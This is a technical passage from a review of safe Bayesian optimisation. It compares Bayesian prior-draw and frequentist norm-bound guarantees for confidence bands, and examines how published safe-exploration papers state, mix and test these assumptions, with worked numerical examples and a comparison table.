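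The 2025 paper on energy-bounded noise gives another bound for the same misfit when readings are otherwise exact. The squared misfits sum to at most ε²t, so the bound applies to g with Γ = ε√t. The bound's multiplier also grows like √t, but the data can reduce it.

For a prior draw, the engineer sets B to the value M from Borell's inequality. For the running-kernel draws above, B = 3.8 and ε = 0.1 hold for at least 95% of machines, and for each of those machines the band fails in at most δ of repeated experiments. Unlike changing the kernel, this works for Matérn draws with α = 1/2. With a Brownian prior, however, the engineer must choose between ε = 0.3, which reduces every lower edge by 0.3 before any noise is accounted for, and a norm bound of 17 or more.

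Some of this margin is unavoidable. Bogunovic and Krause consider a function that is zero everywhere except at one point, where it is higher by ε. An optimiser almost surely never samples that point, so it falls ε short of the maximum at every test. The same problem arises for safety when a function dips by ε at one untested setting. Tests elsewhere can't reveal the dip, so a safety rule must keep a margin of ε however much data it has.

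The engineer must also know ε, although Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm does not require it. That algorithm discards inputs using confidence bands that may not contain the function, which they call "hallucinated". It may discard the best input, but they prove that a nearly optimal one remains. That is acceptable when errors only reduce performance, but in safe exploration such a band can permit an unsafe test. Their paper does not consider safety limits.

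### A working prior that need not be true

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, take the function as fixed and use the Gaussian-process prior only to build a test of which functions fit the data. For a candidate function f, let L(f) be the probability density of the readings if f were the true function. Their prior-to-posterior ratio is

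R(f) = prior density at f / posterior density at f = average of L(g)/L(f) over draws g from the prior

Densities over functions are hard to work with in infinite dimensions, so the proofs use the second form. A large ratio means the data have made f much less plausible than it was before any test.

At the true function, R starts at 1 and behaves like the gambler's fortune behind the martingale bands, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, whatever rule chooses the inputs from earlier readings. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise, the set of functions with R(f) < 1/δ, recomputed after every test, contains the true function at all times. These sets form a confidence sequence.

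Working out the Gaussian average turns the condition R(f) < 1/δ into

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/s² < yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y + ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)

The first term on the right is large when the readings are unlikely under the prior, so a bad prior widens the set instead of invalidating it. After one reading of 1 at x = 0, with s = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the set allows f(0) to differ from the reading by up to 0.34, while the ordinary 95% posterior interval has a half-width of 0.20. If the reading is 5, which is five prior standard deviations from zero, the set allows a difference of up to 0.59.

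Spreading the tests out makes the set much wider. After 20 tests spaced 6 apart, with readings typical of the prior, f can differ from its reading at any one setting by up to 1.09.

The condition involves f only at the tested inputs, so it does not by itself constrain f anywhere else. Neiswanger and Ramdas therefore require the practitioner to choose a class of functions that contains f, for example by bounding the RKHS norm or the slope. They also assume independent Gaussian noise of known variance, and remark that inference would be essentially impossible if both the prior and the noise model were arbitrarily wrong.

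Given a function class, a safe-exploration rule can certify x if every function in both the class and the confidence set is at least h at x. After the single reading of 1, f(0) is at least 0.66. If the slope never exceeds 2, the rule certifies gains up to 0.33 away from 0. If the norm under the running kernel is at most 2, it certifies gains up to 0.34 away, compared with 0.16 for the log-determinant band. As with the band of Teutsch and colleagues, the improvement comes from not multiplying the noise allowance by σ(x) everywhere.

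A slope limit is a physical claim that an engineer may be able to defend. Under such a limit, the kernel affects only the width of the set.

### What the experiments with confidence sequences establish

In their simulations, Neiswanger and Ramdas restricted f to the tested inputs and one candidate input, and replaced the prior density in the ratio with that of a prior whose variance is 1 + γ times as large, with γ = 0.01. They call γ the belief parameter and say that it defines the class implicitly. They did not use an explicit class because finding the lowest value at x over such a class can take a lot of computation.

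The change multiplies R(f) by a factor that grows with the squared norm of f on those inputs, so it acts as a soft norm bound. Applying the gambler's argument again shows that the altered set misses a function of norm ‖f‖, under the working kernel, with probability at most

δ·exp(γ‖f‖²/(2(1 + γ)))

With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, this bound is 5.1% for a norm of 2 and 8.2% for a norm of 10. For a norm of 25, it exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

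In their main simulation they drew one function on [−10, 10] from a squared-exponential prior with length scale 1 and variance 1.5, then analysed it with a working prior of length scale 3 and variance 1. The noise variance was 0.1. After three readings the ordinary posterior band was already too narrow to contain the function, and it still failed to contain it after several dozen. The confidence sequence contained the function throughout, though it was very wide at first and narrowed as data arrived. They report the widths only in plots. A draw with length scale 1 has no finite norm under a kernel with length scale 3, so the bound above offers no guarantee for this function. The only evidence that the implicit class was adequate is that this one simulated function stayed inside the confidence sequence.

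They also used each band to minimise unknown functions, always testing the input with the lowest lower edge and setting no safety limit. Under a wrong prior, the search using the posterior band kept testing near x = 10, while the search using the confidence sequence found the minimum near −3. Under a correct prior, both searches found the minimum, but the posterior band was narrower and its search got there sooner. On the Branin function, a standard two-dimensional test function, the search using the confidence sequence reached the minimum faster under a wrong prior, over ten repetitions of 50 tests.

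When the true noise had twice the assumed standard deviation, the function left the confidence sequence after 10 readings and again after 20. Neiswanger and Ramdas propose raising the ratio R to a power below 1, and in a plot with power 0.75 those failures disappeared. Under their definition, the condition R^0.75 < 1/δ is the same as R < 1/δ′ with a smaller δ′, which is 0.018 when δ is 0.05. The change therefore widens the set by a fixed amount, and no theorem guarantees that this is enough for any particular error in the noise model.

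## How safe-exploration papers state, mix and test the two assumptions

An engineer who uses an algorithm from a paper also relies on its guarantee, so they need to know which assumption the theorem depends on. This is often hard to tell from the abstract and experiments, partly because the two assumptions entered the field together.

### One algorithm, two theorems

Srinivas and colleagues analysed the optimisation algorithm GP-UCB, first for a function drawn from the prior and then for a fixed function of bounded norm. For a finite set of inputs, the two regret bounds differ only in their multiplier. In the bounded-norm case, the algorithm still computes its confidence band from a Gaussian-process prior and Gaussian noise, and Srinivas and colleagues note that both are misspecified.

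They did distinguish the two assumptions in their wording. The bound for prior draws holds with high probability "over samples from the GP", and the bound for the norm ball holds with high probability "(over the noise)". They also state that neither theorem encompasses the other. Many later theorems are stated only "with probability at least 1 − δ", so the reader has to work out from the conditions what is random.

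The field's terms don't reliably show which assumption a paper makes. In *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017) use "Gaussian process bandit optimization" for both the Bayesian and the non-Bayesian viewpoint, and note that "Bayesian optimization" usually means the setting with a random function. Their own theorems all concern fixed functions in the norm ball, although the title uses the term that covers both. Safe-exploration algorithms are called "safe Bayesian optimization", but most of them assume a known bound on the norm, as Tokmak and colleagues observe.

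### Theorems about the norm ball

Sui and colleagues prove the safety of SafeOpt for a function with bounded squared norm and bounded slope, but their problem statement says that the norm assumption allows them to model f "as a sample from a Gaussian process". Taken literally, this is false on a continuous domain, because a function with a finite norm is not a typical sample, though it is true if it means only that they may compute μ and σ with the Gaussian-process formulas.

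A footnote adds that on a finite set of inputs the norm is automatically finite for any universal kernel (one whose RKHS functions can approximate every continuous function). This is correct but gives no value for the bound. The paper's synthetic experiment shows how large the bound would have to be. The experiment used 100 functions sampled from a squared-exponential prior on a 50 × 50 grid of inputs, and ran the algorithm from 100 random safe starting points on each, to check it in situations that "perfectly match our prior assumptions". On these 2,500 points, the smallest norm of a function that matches a draw's values is about √2500 = 50, and a bound of 51 holds for 95% of the draws. With that bound, the theorem's multiplier is at least 72, whereas the Bayesian multiplier for the same grid, with δ = 0.05, is 6.4 at the hundredth test.

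The conference paper does not state which multiplier the experiments used. Its theorem covers functions in the norm ball, but its synthetic test uses functions drawn from the prior.

In the same paper, an experiment with film ratings fits both assumptions. Sui and colleagues described each film by 20 numbers, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the tastes of a training group of customers, and used it as the prior for new customers. The kernel is linear in the 20 numbers, so the RKHS has at most 20 dimensions and every draw has a finite norm. For about 95% of draws, the difference from the average customer has a norm of at most 5.6. The customers are a real population, so the Bayesian reading does not require imagining one.

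Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig extended SafeOpt to several safety functions in a 2016 analysis, published in a journal in 2023. Their theorem again assumes a norm bound, along with a slope limit. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis report in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) that the numerical experiments relied on the Gaussian-process model alone for safety, without the slope limit. In the 2015 drone flights, the researchers likewise used only the confidence band, with a multiplier of 2, to certify controller gains as safe.

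Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, also leave out the slope limit, including in the theorem. Their algorithm tests the input that is most informative about whether some other input is safe. They assume a norm bound B, which they say allows them to use a Gaussian process "as probabilistic model". This wording is more careful than Sui and colleagues' because it does not call the function a sample. They also define "well behaved GPs" as those whose band contains the true safety function, and show that a posterior is well behaved with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the random data, which determine the posterior, with the safety function fixed.

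Bottero and colleagues take the multiplier in their lemma, B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), from Chowdhury and Gopalan, who proved it for a σ with regularisation 1 + 2/T. The 2024 version of Bottero and colleagues' paper instead computes σ with the noise variance, so the lemma fails when the noise is small. Suppose the safety function is zero everywhere, so that B = 0, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 (R = 0.14 by the paper's definition). After one reading with δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 0.50, and the band at the tested input has half-width 0.05 and misses the true value in about 61% of runs. Rescaling the problem by R, as described for Chowdhury and Gopalan's band, makes the lemma hold.

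The experiments may not have used this multiplier. Bottero and colleagues explain that B is hard to estimate, so practitioners usually replace the formula with a constant. Fiedler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt-type algorithms did this, usually with the constant 2.

### Theorems with other assumptions

Amani and colleagues have the only theorem here that assumes prior draws, for both the reward and a separate safety function. They use the Bayesian multiplier with a factor of 2 inside the logarithm because the band must cover two functions. For the 100 inputs and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, the formula gives a multiplier of 4.6 at the first test and 6.8 at the 500th.

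Amani and colleagues say that Sui and colleagues were the first to study this setting. The two papers share a model and an algorithmic goal, but Amani and colleagues assume that the function is drawn from a prior, while the safety theorem for SafeOpt assumes a norm bound. When Amani and colleagues compare their regret bound with SafeOpt's convergence guarantee, they are therefore comparing an average over draws with a guarantee for each function in a norm ball.

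Two of their theorems are headed "g with finite dimensional RKHS" and "g with infinite dimensional RKHS", where g is the safety function. Because g is a draw from the prior, it does not belong to the RKHS in the infinite-dimensional case, although the heading could suggest that it does. The proofs use the RKHS of the kernel only to rewrite σ in terms of its basis functions and to show that enough random tests make σ small. This is valid because σ does not depend on g.

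The description of the test functions is also ambiguous. They are described as "corresponding to SE kernels", which could mean draws from a squared-exponential prior or functions from its RKHS, so we can't tell from the wording whether they match the theorem.

Tokmak and colleagues keep the RKHS assumption but estimate the norm from data. Their 2024 workshop version lists statistical guarantees for the norm estimate, new confidence intervals and a proof of safety, and applies the algorithm to control policies in physics simulators. The safety claim can fail because the estimate is below the true norm or because noise leaves the function outside the band. Since the norm estimate rests on an assumption about a population of functions, the stated probability concerns both that population and the noise.

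Fiedler and colleagues respond to the same difficulty with two algorithms. Real-β-SafeOpt uses a valid norm-based multiplier in the actual code, and so still needs B. LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, takes the band out of the safety rule altogether. It needs a slope limit L and a bound E on the size of the noise. If a reading at x′ is y, then f(x′) is at least y − E, and so x is safe whenever

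y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h

With h = 0, L = 2, E = 0.4 and a reading of 1 at x′ = 0, the rule certifies gains within 0.3 of x′. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, no E strictly bounds it, but the chance that any of 100 readings is more than 0.4 too high is only 0.3%. Under this rule, the multiplier affects only which safe input the algorithm tries next, so an engineer can tune it freely.

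The table sets the theorems beside the experiments. "Norm" means a bound on the RKHS norm of a fixed function.

| Paper | Assumption in the theorem | Multiplier: theorem; experiments | Test functions | Words for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues, 2015 | norm, slope limit, bounded noise | √(2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), with B bounding the squared norm; not stated | 100 prior draws; film ratings; spinal stimulation data from rats | all tests safe "with probability at least 1 − δ" |
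| Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2016 and 2023 | norm, slope limit, sub-Gaussian noise | norm-based; 2 in the 2015 drone flights | flights of a real drone | safe with high probability |
| Amani and colleagues, 2020 | prior draws, Gaussian noise | √(2 ln(2\|D\|t²π²/(6δ))); the algorithm specifies the same | functions "corresponding to SE kernels" | a set of safe actions, with probability at least 1 − δ |
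| Bottero and colleagues, 2024 | norm, sub-Gaussian noise | B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))); a constant described as usual practice | 50 prior draws; fixed formulas; simulated pendulums | all certified inputs safe, at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Tokmak and colleagues, 2025 | RKHS function, norm estimated from data | uses the estimated norm in place of B | physics simulators in the 2024 version | statistical guarantee on the norm, proof of safety |
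| Fiedler and colleagues, 2025 | Real-β-SafeOpt: norm. LoSBO: slope limit and bounded noise | Real-β-SafeOpt: norm-based in both. LoSBO: free choice | synthetic functions, including some that break the model's assumptions | for the band, at least 1 − δ for all inputs and times |

The mismatch is clearest in the rows for Sui and colleagues and for Bottero and colleagues, whose theorems assume a function in the norm ball but whose synthetic functions are prior draws. Bottero and colleagues call their test on draws an "in-model comparison". That description is accurate if the model is the Gaussian-process prior, but their lemma assumes a fixed function with norm B.

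### What a test on prior draws can show

Suppose an algorithm with a norm-based guarantee runs on 50 prior draws and never tests an unsafe input. On a continuous domain, none of the draws has a finite norm, so the guarantee does not apply to any of them, and a failure would not have contradicted it. The experiment instead measures how often the algorithm fails on functions drawn from the prior, which is the quantity the Bayesian theorem bounds.

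An algorithm can even make few unsafe tests on prior draws with a multiplier that has no guarantee under either reading. If f is a draw from the correct prior and the rule tests only inputs where the lower edge of the current band is at least h, a constant multiplier of 2 makes each test unsafe with probability at most 2.3%. Most tests lie well inside the safe region, so the actual share of unsafe tests is lower. Bottero and colleagues report 0.001 for their own algorithm in a row labelled as a percentage, but the figure has to be a fraction, since 0.001% of the 5,000 tests in 50 runs of 100 would be a twentieth of one test. About five tests were therefore unsafe, or 0.1%. An uncorrected band could easily produce that figure on prior draws, so the result is little evidence for the norm-based lemma.

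Both theorems also give a probability of 1 − δ that every test in a run is safe, so they limit the share of runs with at least one unsafe test, not the share of unsafe tests. If the five unsafe tests fell in five different runs, 10% of runs failed, and if they all fell in one run, 2% did. An engineer who had asked for δ = 0.05 would need to know which happened, because only the 2% rate is within that limit.

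The frequentist claim holds for each function separately, so testing it means fixing a function, repeating the whole procedure with fresh noise, counting the failed runs, and then doing the same for other functions. One run on each of 50 functions cannot distinguish a procedure that fails in 4% of runs on every function from one that always fails on two functions and never on the others. At δ = 0.05, the Bayesian theorem allows both, but the frequentist theorem allows only the first. Even if 50 runs on one function contain no failure, the true failure rate for that function could be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Fiedler and colleagues' experiments on the constant multiplier used 10,000 runs per function, which was enough to expose the difference.

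### Test functions from a few kernel slices

The simplest way to make a function of known norm is to sum a few kernel functions with random centres and weights c, compute the norm √(cᵀKc), and rescale the function so that its norm is B. Such a function satisfies the theorem's assumption, but it may be far easier for the confidence bounds to contain than other functions with the same norm.

The running kernel shows why. A slice centred at z has the coefficients eₙ(z) in the basis of the RKHS, and their squares are

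exp(−z²)·z²ⁿ/n!

The shares of a slice's squared norm in successive coefficients are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean z². If z is between −1 and 1, at least 98% of the squared norm lies in the first four coefficients. When the weights are independent with mean zero, the expected squared coefficients of the slices add, so the 98% also applies to the expected squared norm of a sum of any number of slices. A few well-placed readings determine four coefficients well. The band is most at risk from functions whose norm lies in coefficients the data have not yet determined, and random slices rarely produce such functions.

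The one-reading example makes the difference concrete. The engineer has one reading at x = 0, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a band with multiplier 1.96. Compare two functions of norm 2:

- 2·k(·, 1), a single slice. The band misses its value at x = 0.5 in 0.4% of repeated experiments, and no other single slice of norm 2 centred between −1 and 1 does worse.
- 4.25·k(·, 0.5) − 3.71·k(·, 0), a sum of two slices. The band misses its value at x = 0.5 in 51% of repeated experiments.

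The function that is hard to cover is also a sum of very few slices. It is hard to cover because one slice is centred on the tested input and almost cancels the other there, so the measurement is close to zero even though the function rises to 0.97 at x = 0.5. Random centres and independent weights rarely produce this cancellation. This agrees with the 2021 simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, in which sums of slices did not reveal the band's failures.

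Scarlett and colleagues construct hard functions of another kind to prove that no optimiser can achieve regret below a certain bound. Each function is nearly flat except for one bump, which is as narrow as the norm bound B permits. The functions differ in where the bump sits on a grid, which is spaced so that no input is close to optimal for two of them. Turning the bump upside down gives a narrow dip below the safety threshold. A slice always has the width of the kernel, so a dip much narrower than that again needs slices that nearly cancel. Under the squared-exponential kernel, a dip that is exactly zero outside an interval would have infinite norm, so Scarlett and colleagues specify the bump through its Fourier transform.

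A convincing test of a norm-based band would include functions of this kind and report both the average failure rate and that of the worst function. It could find counterexamples, but testing finitely many functions cannot confirm a claim about every function in the ball.

### Why choose the norm ball, and why choose the prior

Those who prefer the norm ball argue that safety concerns the system at hand. Srinivas and colleagues note that their norm-based theorem holds uniformly over functions in the ball, whereas their theorem for draws requires knowing the Gaussian process that f came from. In the spinal-cord application of Sui and colleagues, bad electrode settings are often painful, and a 95% safety guarantee averaged over patients would allow a procedure that always causes pain in one patient out of twenty.

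For a single run with a correct prior, a defender of the prior can rightly say that a patient who knows of nothing that sets her apart from the others faces a 5% risk in either case. The two guarantees differ when the procedure runs repeatedly on the same system. If a robot has to be retuned every month and its safety function is among those the band misses, it will probably fail month after month. Under a valid norm bound, each month's run fails with probability at most 5%, whichever function in the ball the robot has.

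The norm-ball assumption requires a bound B, which is hard to find. Fiedler and colleagues call the need for B "a central obstacle to real-world usage", and *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) makes the same criticism of SafeOpt. That paper also correctly describes SafeOpt's guarantee as a probability "with respect to feedback noise" that is valid only with a known finite norm.

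When B is unknown, Srinivas and colleagues recommend the standard method of guessing a value and doubling it as needed. This works for regret because a wrong guess only reduces performance to some extent. In safe exploration, however, the algorithm may test an unsafe input while the guess is still too small.

The prior does not need the norm bound B, but it assumes Gaussian tails. It also needs the kernel's variance and length scale, which the frequentist reading needs too and which an engineer can interpret in the units they measure.

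Difficulty with B is not by itself a reason to believe the prior, and the papers that document this difficulty turn to other remedies. Fiedler and colleagues use a slope limit, Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm, and the 2023 paper uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts error bars according to how often earlier ones failed. Lederer and colleagues do argue for the prior, which they consider the weaker assumption. The choice is easiest when there is evidence for only one of the two assumptions, as for the motor manufacturer, which has hundreds of measured units but no value for B.

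### One guarantee, written out twice

The abstract of the journal version, by Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), describes an algorithm that can learn about the best reachable safe input "while only evaluating safe parameters with high probability". This phrase leaves open what is random, which safety functions it covers, and whether the probability applies to each test or to all tests together. With δ = 0.05, the Bayesian version would be:

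> Suppose that the safety functions of machines of this type are draws from the Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel k, and the noise is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s. If we pick one machine at random and run the procedure on it once, then with probability at least 95% every input the procedure tests is safe. The 95% is an average over machines and noise, so for some machines the procedure may test an unsafe input in nearly every run.

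The frequentist version would be:

> Suppose the safety function of this machine belongs to the RKHS of k and has norm at most B, and the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale R whatever the earlier readings were. If we run the whole procedure on this machine with fresh noise, then with probability at least 95% every input the procedure tests is safe. The same is true of every other safety function with norm at most B. If the norm is larger than B, the guarantee does not limit how often the procedure fails.

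The Bayesian and frequentist versions need different multipliers. The Bayesian version can use √(2 ln(t²π²/(6δ))) if the procedure tests only inputs where the lower edge of the current band is at least h. Bottero and colleagues also keep every input that an earlier band certified as safe, so their procedure needs the larger multiplier that covers all |D| inputs. The frequentist version can use the log-determinant form. A constant multiplier of 2 is too small for the proof of either version.
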